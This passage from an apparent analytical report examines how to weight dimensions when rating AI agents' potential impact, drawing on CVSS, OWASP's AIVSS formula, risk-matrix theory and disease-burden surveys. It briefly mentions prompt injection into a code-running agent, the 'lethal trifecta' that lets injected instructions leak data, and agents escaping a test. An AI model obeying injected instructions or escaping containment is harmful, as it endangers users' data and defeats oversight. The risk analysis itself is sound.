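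Naik and colleagues tested how much their language models' ratings depended on the evidence. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents got the same result. When the models saw a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 did, although the agents' code had not changed. The choice of files therefore affected the results much more than the models' inconsistency did. The agreement on 27 of 30 agents shows that the scheme is repeatable but not that its ratings are accurate, because models from one family may repeat the same mistakes.

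Even people with long experience of a scoring system can apply it inconsistently. Security specialists use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 by answering a fixed set of questions about each flaw. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated flaws from the first survey again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Differences in training or employer therefore can't fully explain the inconsistency. Most of the users knew about the system's problems and still found it useful.

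CVSS assessors rate a flaw in a known piece of software. An assessor of an agent also has to decide what the agent is, where it acts and how much control it has, and the efficacy matrix allows assessors to disagree about all three.

### What consistent assessment needs

Two assessors can't agree on a rating unless they are rating the same thing. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by its model and version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, and by the date this configuration was in force. Published tests often omit much of this. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models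 or fully specified the software environment. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and in one pass, so a second person needs to check these figures.

The assessors also need the same description of the environment and the same list of tools. The fall from 27 matches in 30 to 11 in 22 shows how much can depend on what an assessor happens to see. For a payment agent, the description would cover the accounts it can reach, its transaction limits, and how long the bank holds each payment. It should also include evidence of what human reviewers do in practice. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and occasionally planting a wrong but harmless proposal to see whether they catch it. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent should get the same rating as one that acts without prior approval.

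A complete list of tools may be hard to produce. At the payments company Stripe, one internal platform connects an agent service to more than a thousand tools and skills, and staff keep creating new agents on it. Hsu and colleagues propose rating such a platform by the most that any agent on it could do, provided that software enforces the limit. If a company with a mixture of old systems can't produce a list, they recommend close scrutiny whatever the company claims about the agent. The equivalent for an impact rating would be to assume that the agent has the widest access nobody has ruled out.

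Rating rules need worked examples. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rating of AlphaGo would be more useful if they specified whether "control" means winning the game or changing things outside it. An example for a bank transfer could show which column of the matrix to use and why, and one for a chatbot could show whether to rate a conversation or the whole service. Borderline cases are the most useful, since assessors are unlikely to disagree about something like a meeting reminder. Seah and colleagues similarly recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass for ambiguous tasks.

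Training would give assessors practice on these cases before they rate real deployments. They could rate a set of cases separately, compare their reasons, and then rate a new set to see whether their agreement had improved. The training should cover when to leave a rating blank, because the annotators in the joint exercise differed on this. Repeating some cases months later would also make sense, because many CVSS users changed their minds.

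Whoever runs the scheme should publish agreement figures for each dimension, since a single average could hide a dimension on which assessors disagree. For example, they might agree almost perfectly on environment type but hardly at all on control level. Hsu and colleagues plan to begin with a test in which different people classify the same example deployments using the shared vocabulary. They list the consistency of ratings for autonomy and types of action as an open research question.

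A rating must lapse when the deployment changes. For each profile, Hsu and colleagues list the changes that cancel it or require some retesting, including new tools, wider credentials, weaker controls and a new model version. The profiles in their two worked examples last one month or until the first such change, whichever comes sooner. A change in the agent's permissions should trigger an immediate review of its impact rating, even if the agent has behaved perfectly. So should a change outside the agent, such as the shop's switch to instant refunds.

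### Consistent ratings can still be wrong

Assessors who followed all of these steps could agree completely and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the efficacy matrix overrates robot vacuum cleaners, but any two careful assessors would give them the same rating. If a sample contained a hundred vacuum cleaner models and a few systems with other ratings, the assessors' kappa might be close to perfect. More training would make assessors repeat the error more consistently, because the error comes from the matrix's rule.

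Low agreement among assessors limits the validity of their ratings, since conflicting ratings of the same agent can't all be right. Measuring agreement first is therefore worthwhile, because it takes less work than finding out what an agent could really do.

One way to test validity is to change a single feature of a deployment and check whether the rating responds as it should. If a hospital gives a read-only agent permission to change prescriptions, the agent's rating for control of prescriptions should rise, but it should stay the same if the hospital only gives the agent a friendlier tone. A time horizon would fail the first part of this test, because the new permission would not make the model better at software tasks.

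Hsu and colleagues want to know which parts of their profile best predict real incidents. Predicting incidents is a good test of a risk rating but a weaker test of a rating of potential, because incidents also depend on safeguards. A powerful agent behind strong safeguards may go years without an incident, while a weak agent with poor safeguards may cause a small one every week.

A more direct test would be to give a skilled person the agent's exact credentials in a copy of the environment and ask them to cause the largest change they can. If the profile lists a $200 limit for the refund agent and the tester sends $500, the profile is wrong, however many assessors agreed on it.

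## Why weightings across domains are hard to agree

Assessors could measure every figure in an impact profile correctly and still disagree about which of two agents could have the greater impact. Before anyone stopped them, the refund agent could cost its shop up to $120,000 and the medicine agent could give 240 patients an overdose. Ranking the two requires a weighting, which sets how much of a difference on one dimension offsets a given difference on another. An assessor who gave both agents the same score would in effect be pricing an overdose at $500 ($120,000 divided by 240). Few people would endorse that price, but any score that combines money and injuries implies some price per injury.

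### What ordinal ratings leave out

The type of scale determines which arithmetic makes sense. Money is on a ratio scale, where $200 is twice $100. Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Control levels and environment types are both ordinal, so any other increasing numbers could replace the labels 1, 2 and 3.

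Different labels can change the result, though. Suppose an assessor numbers the simulated, mediated and physical environments 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and keeps the matrix's additive rule. A robot vacuum cleaner, with constrained control of a physical environment, then scores 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, while an agent with comprehensive control of a mediated environment scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The published matrix has them in the opposite order, with the vacuum cleaner at E.3 and the other agent at E.4. The definitions of the three environments give no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

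Better measurement would solve only part of this problem. The shop's dollars and the hospital's patients are already counted on ratio scales, but there is no agreed rate for converting one into the other.

### Three agents tied at E.3

Doubling the weight of either dimension breaks the matrix's three-way tie at E.3, in opposite directions:

| Agent | Equal weights: control + environment − 1 | Environment doubled: control + 2 × environment − 2 | Control doubled: 2 × control + environment − 2 |
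|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, physical | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Intermediate, mediated | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Comprehensive, simulated | 3 | 3 | 5 |

With 2 subtracted, the weakest agent that can act still scores 1, but the top of the scale rises from 5 to 7, so scores are comparable only within a column.

Someone worried about physical injury might reasonably double the weight on environment, while someone worried about powerful agents escaping from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might reasonably double the weight on control. The formula provides no basis for choosing between these weightings.

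Disagreement over weights can change only some of the rankings. The nine cells for agents that can act make 36 pairs. In 27 of these, one agent is at least as high as the other on both dimensions, so no positive weights can reverse their order. In the other nine, one agent has more control and the other acts in a more consequential environment. The published matrix rates the two agents equally in five of those nine pairs and ranks one above the other in four.

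Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the weightings between simulated, mediated and physical domains may need adjusting. This could mean changing how much environment counts relative to control, as in the table, or changing the spacing between the three environments, as in the vacuum cleaner example. A standard would have to settle both.

### OWASP's equal weights

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community-led security organisation, publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates a security flaw in an agent from 0 to 10. Version 0.8, a draft, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that the project expected to reach version 1.0 in 2026.

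An assessor starts with the flaw's ordinary CVSS score and then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- autonomy
- tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- lasting memory
- changing identity
- work with other agents
- self-modification

The sum of the ten determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent fills:

uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

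AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier runs from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already exploit, with a default of 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent.

In OWASP's first example, an attacker plants instructions in an internet-facing agent that can write and run code on a company's internal systems. The CVSS base is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0, so:

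uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52

AIVSS = 9.4 + 0.52 = 9.9 after rounding

Adding up ten factors without weights gives them all equal weight. Full autonomy and broad, high-authority tools together add 2 to the factor sum, and so do a language interface and opacity. If the CVSS base is 5, either pair raises the score by 5 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.97. This seems plainly wrong for causal impact, because an agent that can change a live system without asking has much more potential than one that takes instructions in English and keeps poor logs. OWASP publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each kind of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use it. Equal weights are easy to apply, though, and unequal weights chosen without evidence would also be guesses.

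A weighted sum also misses how properties combine. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes what the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data because of one hostile instruction in a document, but not if it has no way to send data out. The ability to communicate externally therefore matters far more in an agent that has the other two properties than in one that has neither, and a fixed weight can't reflect that difference.

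The weight of the ten factors relative to technical severity isn't fixed either. Because the score can't exceed 10, one factor at full value adds about 0.06 to the score of a flaw with a CVSS base of 9.4, but 0.77 if the base is 2.1.

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, so the gap between 5 and 6 need not represent the same difference in real-world impact as the gap between 9 and 10. It advises users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are in the Critical band (9.0 and above). This is good advice, but the same problem arises earlier in the calculation, because the formula adds factor scores that are also ordinal. Nobody has shown that the step from no autonomy to partial autonomy is as big as the step from partial to full autonomy.

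The bands make small scoring choices matter more. In one example, an employee corrupts the database that a public relations agent relies on. This scores 8.9, which is in the High band. If the assessor had scored the agent's tools 1 instead of 0.5, the total would have been 9.1, which is in the Critical band.

The mitigation factor determines how much safeguards lower a severity score. It multiplies the score by 0.83 for partial safeguards and by 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional. Its designers agreed on the value and plan to check it against data from real deployments. With strong safeguards, even the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7, in the Medium band, and the flaw that scored 9.9 would fall to 6.6. If the floor were 0.71, the same flaw would score 7.0 and count as High. A company might face a stricter release process because of that 0.04 difference.

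### Risk matrices

Safety managers met similar problems long before AI agents. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

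These results assume that a true answer exists. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, explains that Cox defines risk as probability times impact, each between 0 and 1. To calculate the chance of ranking two risks wrongly, the post also assumes that probability and impact are independent and that every value is equally likely.

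Cox then asks what a sensible matrix would look like, and sets three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every red risk is larger than every green one.
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in probability and impact can't turn a green risk red without passing through yellow.
- **Consistent colouring:** cells that cover the same levels of risk have the same colour, at least for red and green.

Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets all of them. The lowest row and lowest column are green, the cell in the highest row and highest column is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

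Even this matrix ranks some risks in the wrong order. Suppose it divides both scales at one third and two thirds. A risk with a probability of 0.95 and an impact of 0.30 is green because its impact is low. Its product is 0.285. A risk with 0.35 on both scales is yellow, but its product is 0.1225, so the green risk is more than twice as large. The matrix still reliably separates red risks from green ones, which may be enough for a first sort.

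Cox's theorem doesn't directly apply to the efficacy matrix, because no underlying quantity defines an agent's potential. But suppose potential were control multiplied by the stakes, with both running from 0 to 1. A matrix that met Cox's conditions would put every agent at the lowest control level in the lowest category, however high the stakes, because the product would always be near zero. The efficacy matrix spreads these agents from E.1 to E.3. On this assumption, both the rule for combining the dimensions and the choice of environment type make the vacuum cleaner's rating too high.

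Organisations still produce matrices. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) describes a colour-coded grid that sets six types of agent, from unapproved tools to custom in-house agents, against four levels of governance. Green means the agent has adequate governance, and red means nobody should run it. The colours contain a weighting, because the borders between them set how much extra governance makes up for a more powerful type of agent. Cox's proofs don't cover this grid, because it doesn't estimate probability times impact.

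Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Cox advises using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements they contain. In assessments of AI agents, Cox's advice is easier to follow, because few assessors have the data for a fully quantitative estimate.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

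Ranking agents on each dimension and then combining the rankings seems to avoid the need for an exchange rate. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show what can go wrong. They treat a benchmark with several tests as an election in which the tests are voters and the AI models are candidates, and they apply a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. No method that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

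- No single test decides every result.
- If every test ranks A above B, the combined ranking does too.
- Whether A finishes above B depends only on how the tests rank those two, not on where they rank anything else.
- The method works for every possible pattern of rankings, with at least three tests and three models.

The third condition is the one that usually fails in practice. Take nine tests and score each model by how many times it beats another model:

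| Tests | Ranking of A, B and C | Ranking after D enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A and B start tied with 10 wins each. When D is added, B beats D on all nine tests and A beats D on only six, so B now leads by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of A and B is unchanged on every test. If a regulator imposed extra duties on the top-ranked agent, B's developer could incur them because another company had released D.

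The efficacy matrix doesn't have this problem, because it rates each agent alone. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover the matrix, because the matrix goes beyond rankings and counts a step of control as equal to a step of environment, but people disagree about how much one should count relative to the other.

Averaging scores also falls outside the theorem, but a test with a wide range of scores can dominate the average, and progress on an easy test counts as much as progress on a hard one. Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests in a benchmark disagreed with one another, the more the overall ranking changed after alterations that should have made no difference, such as adding random labels to a test. A single ranking that combines dimensions as different as reversibility and scale is therefore likely to be unstable.

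The best reply to Zhang and Hardt is that real measures rarely produce every possible pattern of rankings. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show that a simple majority vote between each pair of models gives a consistent ranking if the measures are related in certain ways. This happens, for instance, if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. They tested this on results for language models in 57 school and professional subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time with three measures of accuracy, and in 80.84% of cases with one measure each of accuracy, running time and output length. In the remaining cases the ranking could be circular, as on formal logic, where GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4.

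Reversibility, scale and speed are probably more like the mixed set than three versions of accuracy, but nobody will know until someone ranks many real deployments on all three.

Even when majority voting works, the assessor still sets weights by choosing the dimensions. The medicine agent has more potential than the refund agent on reversibility and speed, while the refund agent could affect more people, so the medicine agent wins by two votes to one. If the assessor adds the amount of money at stake as a dimension, the vote is tied at two each. The vote also ignores the size of the differences, so being able to affect one more customer counts as much as being able to cause a death.

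### Money, health and rights

A single scale can give different kinds of harm similar scores, as OWASP's examples show. In one, false data causes an agent to shut off a city's water supply, and the flaw scores 9.2. In another, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and the flaw scores 9.3. The water attack scores slightly lower partly because it requires a trusted laptop on the plant's network, which concerns likelihood more than potential. But the base score also grades damage to computer systems, not to the people who depend on them. The water shutdown gets the same top grade for loss of availability as a chain of crashed software agents in a third example.

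Societies compare money and health all the time, though some people object that the two can't be compared. Courts award damages for injuries, and governments decide how much to spend on safer roads. They couldn't do this if a common rate were impossible in principle. This argument is convincing for many harms, but it shows only that somebody with authority can set a rate for one purpose. A court's figure for a broken leg may be wrong for deciding how closely to supervise a hospital's AI agent.

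Rights are harder to weigh against money. Some people hold that no saving can make up for an agent that wrongly denies people a benefit because of their ethnicity. This gives rights infinite weight, so money would matter only when two agents were equal on rights. Others would give rights a finite weight, accepting a small risk of such errors if the agent got urgent payments to far more people. The two sides cannot compromise on a weight halfway between theirs, because there is no halfway point between a finite number and infinity.

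### Rare catastrophes and frequent small losses

The right weight on a catastrophe depends on who would bear it, even when the facts about the agent are the same. Suppose one purchasing agent makes 1,000 mistakes a year that cost $300 each. Another makes no small mistakes but has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $300 million. Both have an expected loss of $300,000 a year. A company worth $50 million might reasonably prefer the first agent, because the second could bankrupt it. An insurer that covers thousands of such companies might be indifferent if the failures were independent. But if all the companies ran copies of the same agent, one fault could hit them together, and the insurer would have to worry too.

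Risk matrices do particularly badly here. Cox found that they can be worse than useless when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose every risk's probability and impact add up to 0.75, and a matrix splits both scales at 0.5. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15 rates medium because one of the two is high, but multiplying them gives a risk of only 0.09. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 rates low because neither is high, but multiplying them gives 0.14. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so an assessor would rank them more accurately by choosing at random than by using the matrix.

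A rating of potential can avoid part of the difficulty because it leaves out likelihood. The assessor would record $300 million for the second agent and ignore how rarely the loss occurs. However, almost any agent could do something terrible through a long enough chain of coincidences. An agent that sends email could in principle start a bank run. Assessors therefore have to exclude far-fetched events, and any rule for doing so weights events by likelihood.

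### Differences between sectors

A hospital might give most weight to reversibility, while a trading firm might care more about speed, because its positions can lose value in seconds. But if the two used different weights, a score of 4 from one wouldn't mean the same as a 4 from the other, and a regulator responsible for both still couldn't compare their agents.

However, much of this disagreement may be about facts rather than weights. Environment type is a crude measure of what is at stake, so sectors need special weights to correct it. A hospital would have to raise the weight of the physical column for infusion pumps, and a maker of household appliances would have to lower it for vacuum cleaners. If assessors recorded how many people an agent could injure and how badly, the pump and the vacuum cleaner would get very different figures without these adjustments. The two sectors could then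 use the same rate for injuries and differ only in how many their agents could cause.

Better measurement would still leave some real differences between sectors. A professional trader accepts the risk of losing money, but a patient under anaesthetic hasn't agreed to bear the risk of an agent's mistake. A sector whose customers can't refuse a risk has reason to weight the same injury more heavily than one whose customers can.

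### Missing incident data

Records of past incidents could help with the factual part of the weights by showing which features of agents lead to the most harm. These records are starting to accumulate. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2025 review of agent security listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cited known flaws, vendors' warnings and breaches for nearly every category of risk.

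The records cover some agents much better than others. Of the 53 projects that OWASP tracked, 28 were coding agents. The workflow automation tool n8n had the most security advisories (57), followed by the coding agent Claude Code (22). VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports that advisory counts appear to depend on how widely people use a project and how active its community is, as well as how autonomous it is. Weights fitted to these counts would partly measure where researchers had looked. A hospital's agent that nobody outside the hospital can examine might have no advisories.

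An advisory also records a weakness, not the harm that followed. Even counting incidents is difficult. In March 2026, someone put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. It stayed online for three hours, during which the package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A database could count this as one incident or as thousands, and the choice would change how much weight it seemed right to give to scale.

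Standard-setters can publish provisional weights before records are complete and correct them as data arrive, as OWASP plans to do with its mitigation floor. They can also run experiments, such as repeating a skilled tester's attempt to cause damage while varying the permissions. These methods work for frequent, visible failures, but they provide little information about catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and data can't determine the dollar value of an overdose.

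### Weights and actual influence

A committee could agree on weights and still produce scores that don't reflect them. A factor affects a ranking only if it varies between the things being ranked. OWASP's ten worked examples all score 1 for opacity, so it doesn't affect their order, although it has the same weight as every other factor. Autonomy scores 1 in nine of them and 0.5 in the tenth. Scores for changing identity range from 0 to 1, and that factor does far more to separate the examples.

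The ten factors together barely affect the ranking either. OWASP says its method can significantly reorder flaws compared with their CVSS scores, and in principle it can. A flaw with a base score of 2.1 in an agent that scores 1 on every factor would get 9.8, ahead of a flaw with a base score of 9.3 in an agent that scores 0 on all of them. But before rounding, the uplift reverses only one of the 45 pairs among the examples, placing a chain of agent failures above the extortion of the chief executive, and breaks one tie. The CVSS base score determines the order of the other pairs, because the examples differ much more in their base scores than in their factor sums.

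Opacity still raises all ten scores, and could lift one into a higher band. In a more varied group, where some agents keep full logs and others keep none, it would also affect the order. The people who set the weights can check each factor's influence by scoring a realistic sample of deployments, then removing one factor at a time to see how the scores and order change. But the result holds only for that sample. If most developers later improved their logging, opacity would lose influence again even if its weight stayed the same.

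### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Some disputes about weights would end if both sides had the same information. Suppose one assessor thinks an AI financial adviser has much less potential than an AI trader, and another thinks the two are nearly equal. If the first assumes that clients check the advice and the second assumes that they approve everything, a record of what clients do should bring their ratings closer. No such record would settle a disagreement about whether losing a year's savings is worse than breaking a leg. Assessors could tell the two kinds of dispute apart by each rating the agents again using the other's factual assumptions. Any remaining difference would come from their values or from reading the question differently.

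By this test, much of the dispute about simulated, mediated and physical environments is factual. Evaluators can measure how often people stop bad outputs and whether effects stay inside a simulation, and the answers will differ between deployments. The rest of the dispute is about how much the effects matter once they reach somebody, which is mainly a question of values.

Surveys of experts often mix the two. In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank ten kinds of agent risk by severity. They put access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, critical systems come seventh and goal manipulation comes last. The comparison is loose because each example is a single scenario, while the contributors ranked whole categories. The mismatch could mean that the formula's weights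 are wrong, that the scenarios are unusually mild, or that the contributors care more about some harms than the formula's weights reflect.

The contributors' average ratings for the risks had a spread of only 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the risks are tightly linked. It could equally be a sign of disagreement, because if half the experts put a risk first and the other half put it last, its average would be in the middle. The contributors' comments suggest that cascading failures ranked low because people saw them as consequences of other failures, not because they thought the damage would be small. Those contributors may have agreed with everyone else about the facts and the values but interpreted the question differently.

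## Ways to set weights or to do without them

People who disagree about weights can still agree on most rankings, since only nine of the 36 pairs of cells above E.0 in the efficacy matrix need weights to rank one cell above the other. The order within each of those nine pairs depends on how many steps of control one step of environment is worth.

### How much depends on the weights

Call that number w. Then:

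score = control + w × environment

The published matrix sets w at 1. It also subtracts 1 from the total, which doesn't affect the order. In the nine disputed pairs, the order depends on how far one agent leads on control and the other on environment.

| Lead in control | Lead in environment | Number of pairs | The agent that leads on environment ranks higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 steps | 2 | w is above 0.5 |
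| 1 or 2 steps | The same | 5 | w is above 1 |
| 2 steps | 1 step | 2 | w is above 2 |

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation over a range of weights to see which results change. Suppose one group of assessors wants w to be 1.2 and another wants 1.8. Both groups put all 36 pairs in the same order, so they don't need to agree on a number. If the groups want 0.8 and 1.25, they disagree about the five pairs in the middle row and can report those five as undecided. These results assume that the steps on each dimension are evenly spaced, so a thorough analysis would vary the spacing too.

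The same approach works when the dimensions have units. If we count only money and injuries, the refund agent and the medicine agent rank equally when an overdose is as bad as losing $500. Anyone who thinks an overdose is worse than that can rank the medicine agent higher without deciding how much worse.

Ranking without weights can't correct a bad dimension. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner outranks ChatGPT-3.5 at every positive value of w. Ranking this way also settles fewer comparisons as dimensions are added. If two agents' positions on each dimension were unrelated and never tied, one agent would lead on every dimension half the time with two dimensions, a quarter of the time with three, and one time in 16 with five.

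Comparing a deployment with its own earlier version is easier. When the shop switches to instant refunds, its agent gets worse on reversibility and response margin and no better on anything else, so the agent's potential rises under any weighting.

### Expert comparisons in version 4.0 of CVSS

Some comparisons will still need weights, which security specialists have long experience of setting. In CVSS, an assessor answers questions about a software flaw, and the answers make up a vector. For version 3, the committee that maintains CVSS sorted some real flaws into severity levels and then wrote an equation to fit those levels. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, note that critics found parts of the equation unintuitive and unjustified.

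For version 4.0, the committee built the scores from experts' comparisons. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, describes six steps:

1. Group the 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, because experts could never compare them all.
2. Ask experts to compare the sets and say which is more severe.
3. Treat each comparison as a chess match and rank the sets with Elo, the system that rates chess players.
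4. Mark the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. Five of the committee's 30 or more members did this, and the committee averaged their choices.
5. Fit the sets into the scores available in each band, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for critical. Sets with similar Elo points share a score.
6. Adjust the scores slightly, so that changing any answer moves the score by at least 0.1.

Because the experts judged whole combinations of answers, they could treat a property as serious only when it occurs with certain others, which simply adding up factors does not allow. Experts assessing agents this way could rate the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication far above any two of the three.

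Elo points have a drawback, though. In chess, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64% against the weaker player. A lead in CVSS likewise predicts how often an expert would call one set more severe, but not how much more severe it is. If every expert agreed that one flaw was slightly worse than another, the worse flaw would win every match and end up far ahead.

The scores can match expert opinion closely. Mell and colleagues tested the version 3 equation by asking 12 committee members to compare 66 vectors, which covered 90% of the flaws in the US national database. The official scores differed from the nearest set of scores that fitted the combined answers by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. But this shows agreement only with the people who maintain the system. Mell (2021) points out in *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion*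 that security usually has no directly measurable truth to check a score against.

Critics object that no single score can suit everyone who uses the software. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations. In *CVSS is dead to us*, he describes a flaw that his team rated as low severity. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.1, which is critical. Stenberg suggested 5.3, and within 90 minutes CISA changed the score to 3.4 without explanation. He doesn't expect CVSS 4.0 to help, because each user would need a different score.

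Other scoring systems also produce different results. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four of them to 600 flaws in Microsoft products, and only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. This is partly because the systems measure different things. For example, CVSS grades severity, while EPSS predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) also found strong disagreement between scores for flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. It suggests a composite score, which would need its own weights.

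Parts of CVSS 4.0 are already in use for agents. OWASP's formula starts from a CVSS 4.0 score, and *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calculates such scores for skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. A standards group could also borrow the CVSS procedure. An impact profile with five dimensions and three levels on each has 243 combinations, slightly fewer than the 270 sets in CVSS. One expert could sort them with about 1,900 comparisons, many of them obvious because one combination is at least as high as the other on every dimension. Finding the experts is harder, because few people have seen many kinds of agent fail, whereas security specialists had worked with earlier versions of CVSS for well over a decade.

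### Public surveys in the Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study compares conditions as different as deafness and depression by giving each a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. A year with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as losing a fifth of a year of life. In the 1990s, a small group of health professionals set the weights. After years of criticism, Salomon, Vos and colleagues based new weights on surveys of the public in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012).

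They surveyed 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the US, and another 16,328 online. Each question briefly described two people with different conditions and asked which was healthier. The household surveys used descriptions of at most 35 words, without medical terms. This produced 379,492 answers covering 220 conditions, which the researchers turned into a scale with a probit model:

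P(people call A healthier than B) = Φ(health of A − health of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap is 0.5 units if 69% of people choose A, 1 unit if 84% do, and about 2 units if 98% do.

As with Elo, the gap between two agents' scores reflects how often people agree on which has more potential. Everybody would say that an agent that can injure 101 people has more potential than one that can injure 100, so the model would put the two far apart despite the small difference.

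Salomon and colleagues used a different kind of question to tie the scale to 0 and 1. They asked some online respondents to compare the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent illness. If someone thinks that preventing 5,000 cases of a condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, each case has a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. A survey about agents would need similar questions, such as how many frozen bank accounts would be as serious as one wrong dose.

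The countries agreed more than many critics had expected. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These figures are slightly inflated because the pooled results include the survey in question, but the Tanzanian and online surveys also had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. It probably helped that Salomon and colleagues asked who was healthier rather than whose life was worse, since the answer to the second question depends more on things like insurance and family support. Surveys about agents could likewise ask people which agent could change more, rather than which one they would prefer to ban.

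However, two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. If one country's weights were all double another's, the correlation would be perfect. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries*, a survey of 37,318 people, found that its weights correlated highly with those from the study's 2013 revision, but 55 of the 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two.

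Some individual weights are hard to believe. In the 2012 paper, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033, the same as a broken foot. The 2013 revision raised it to 0.215, and *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* puts it at 0.669. Wording may explain part of the change. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, a European survey that followed the 2010 method, modified the descriptions of 33 conditions. Even a very large sample can produce implausible weights. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, point out that complete hearing loss was rated less severe than profound hearing loss in a Chinese survey of 468,541 people.

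A 35-word description of an AI agent could mislead people even more easily than one of an illness, because most people have experienced illness but few have seen what an agent can do with a login to a payment system. It would be safer to ask the public about outcomes, such as losing a month's pay or receiving the wrong dose of a medicine, and have specialists work out which outcomes an agent could cause.

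### The EU's environmental weights and ISO's restriction

Environmental assessors have tried both setting common weights and restricting their use. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal, and the European Union's Environmental Footprint method sorts those effects into 16 categories. *Development of a weighting approach for the Environmental Footprint* (Sala, Cerutti and Pant, 2018) combined weights from three sources: a survey of the public, a survey of life-cycle specialists, and expert ratings on criteria including how widely an effect spreads, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

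They then multiplied each weight by a factor for how robust the data and models were, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

| Category | Weight before adjustment | Robustness factor | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 12.90% | 0.87 | 21.06% |
| Toxic effects that cause cancer | 6.80% | 0.17 | 2.13% |

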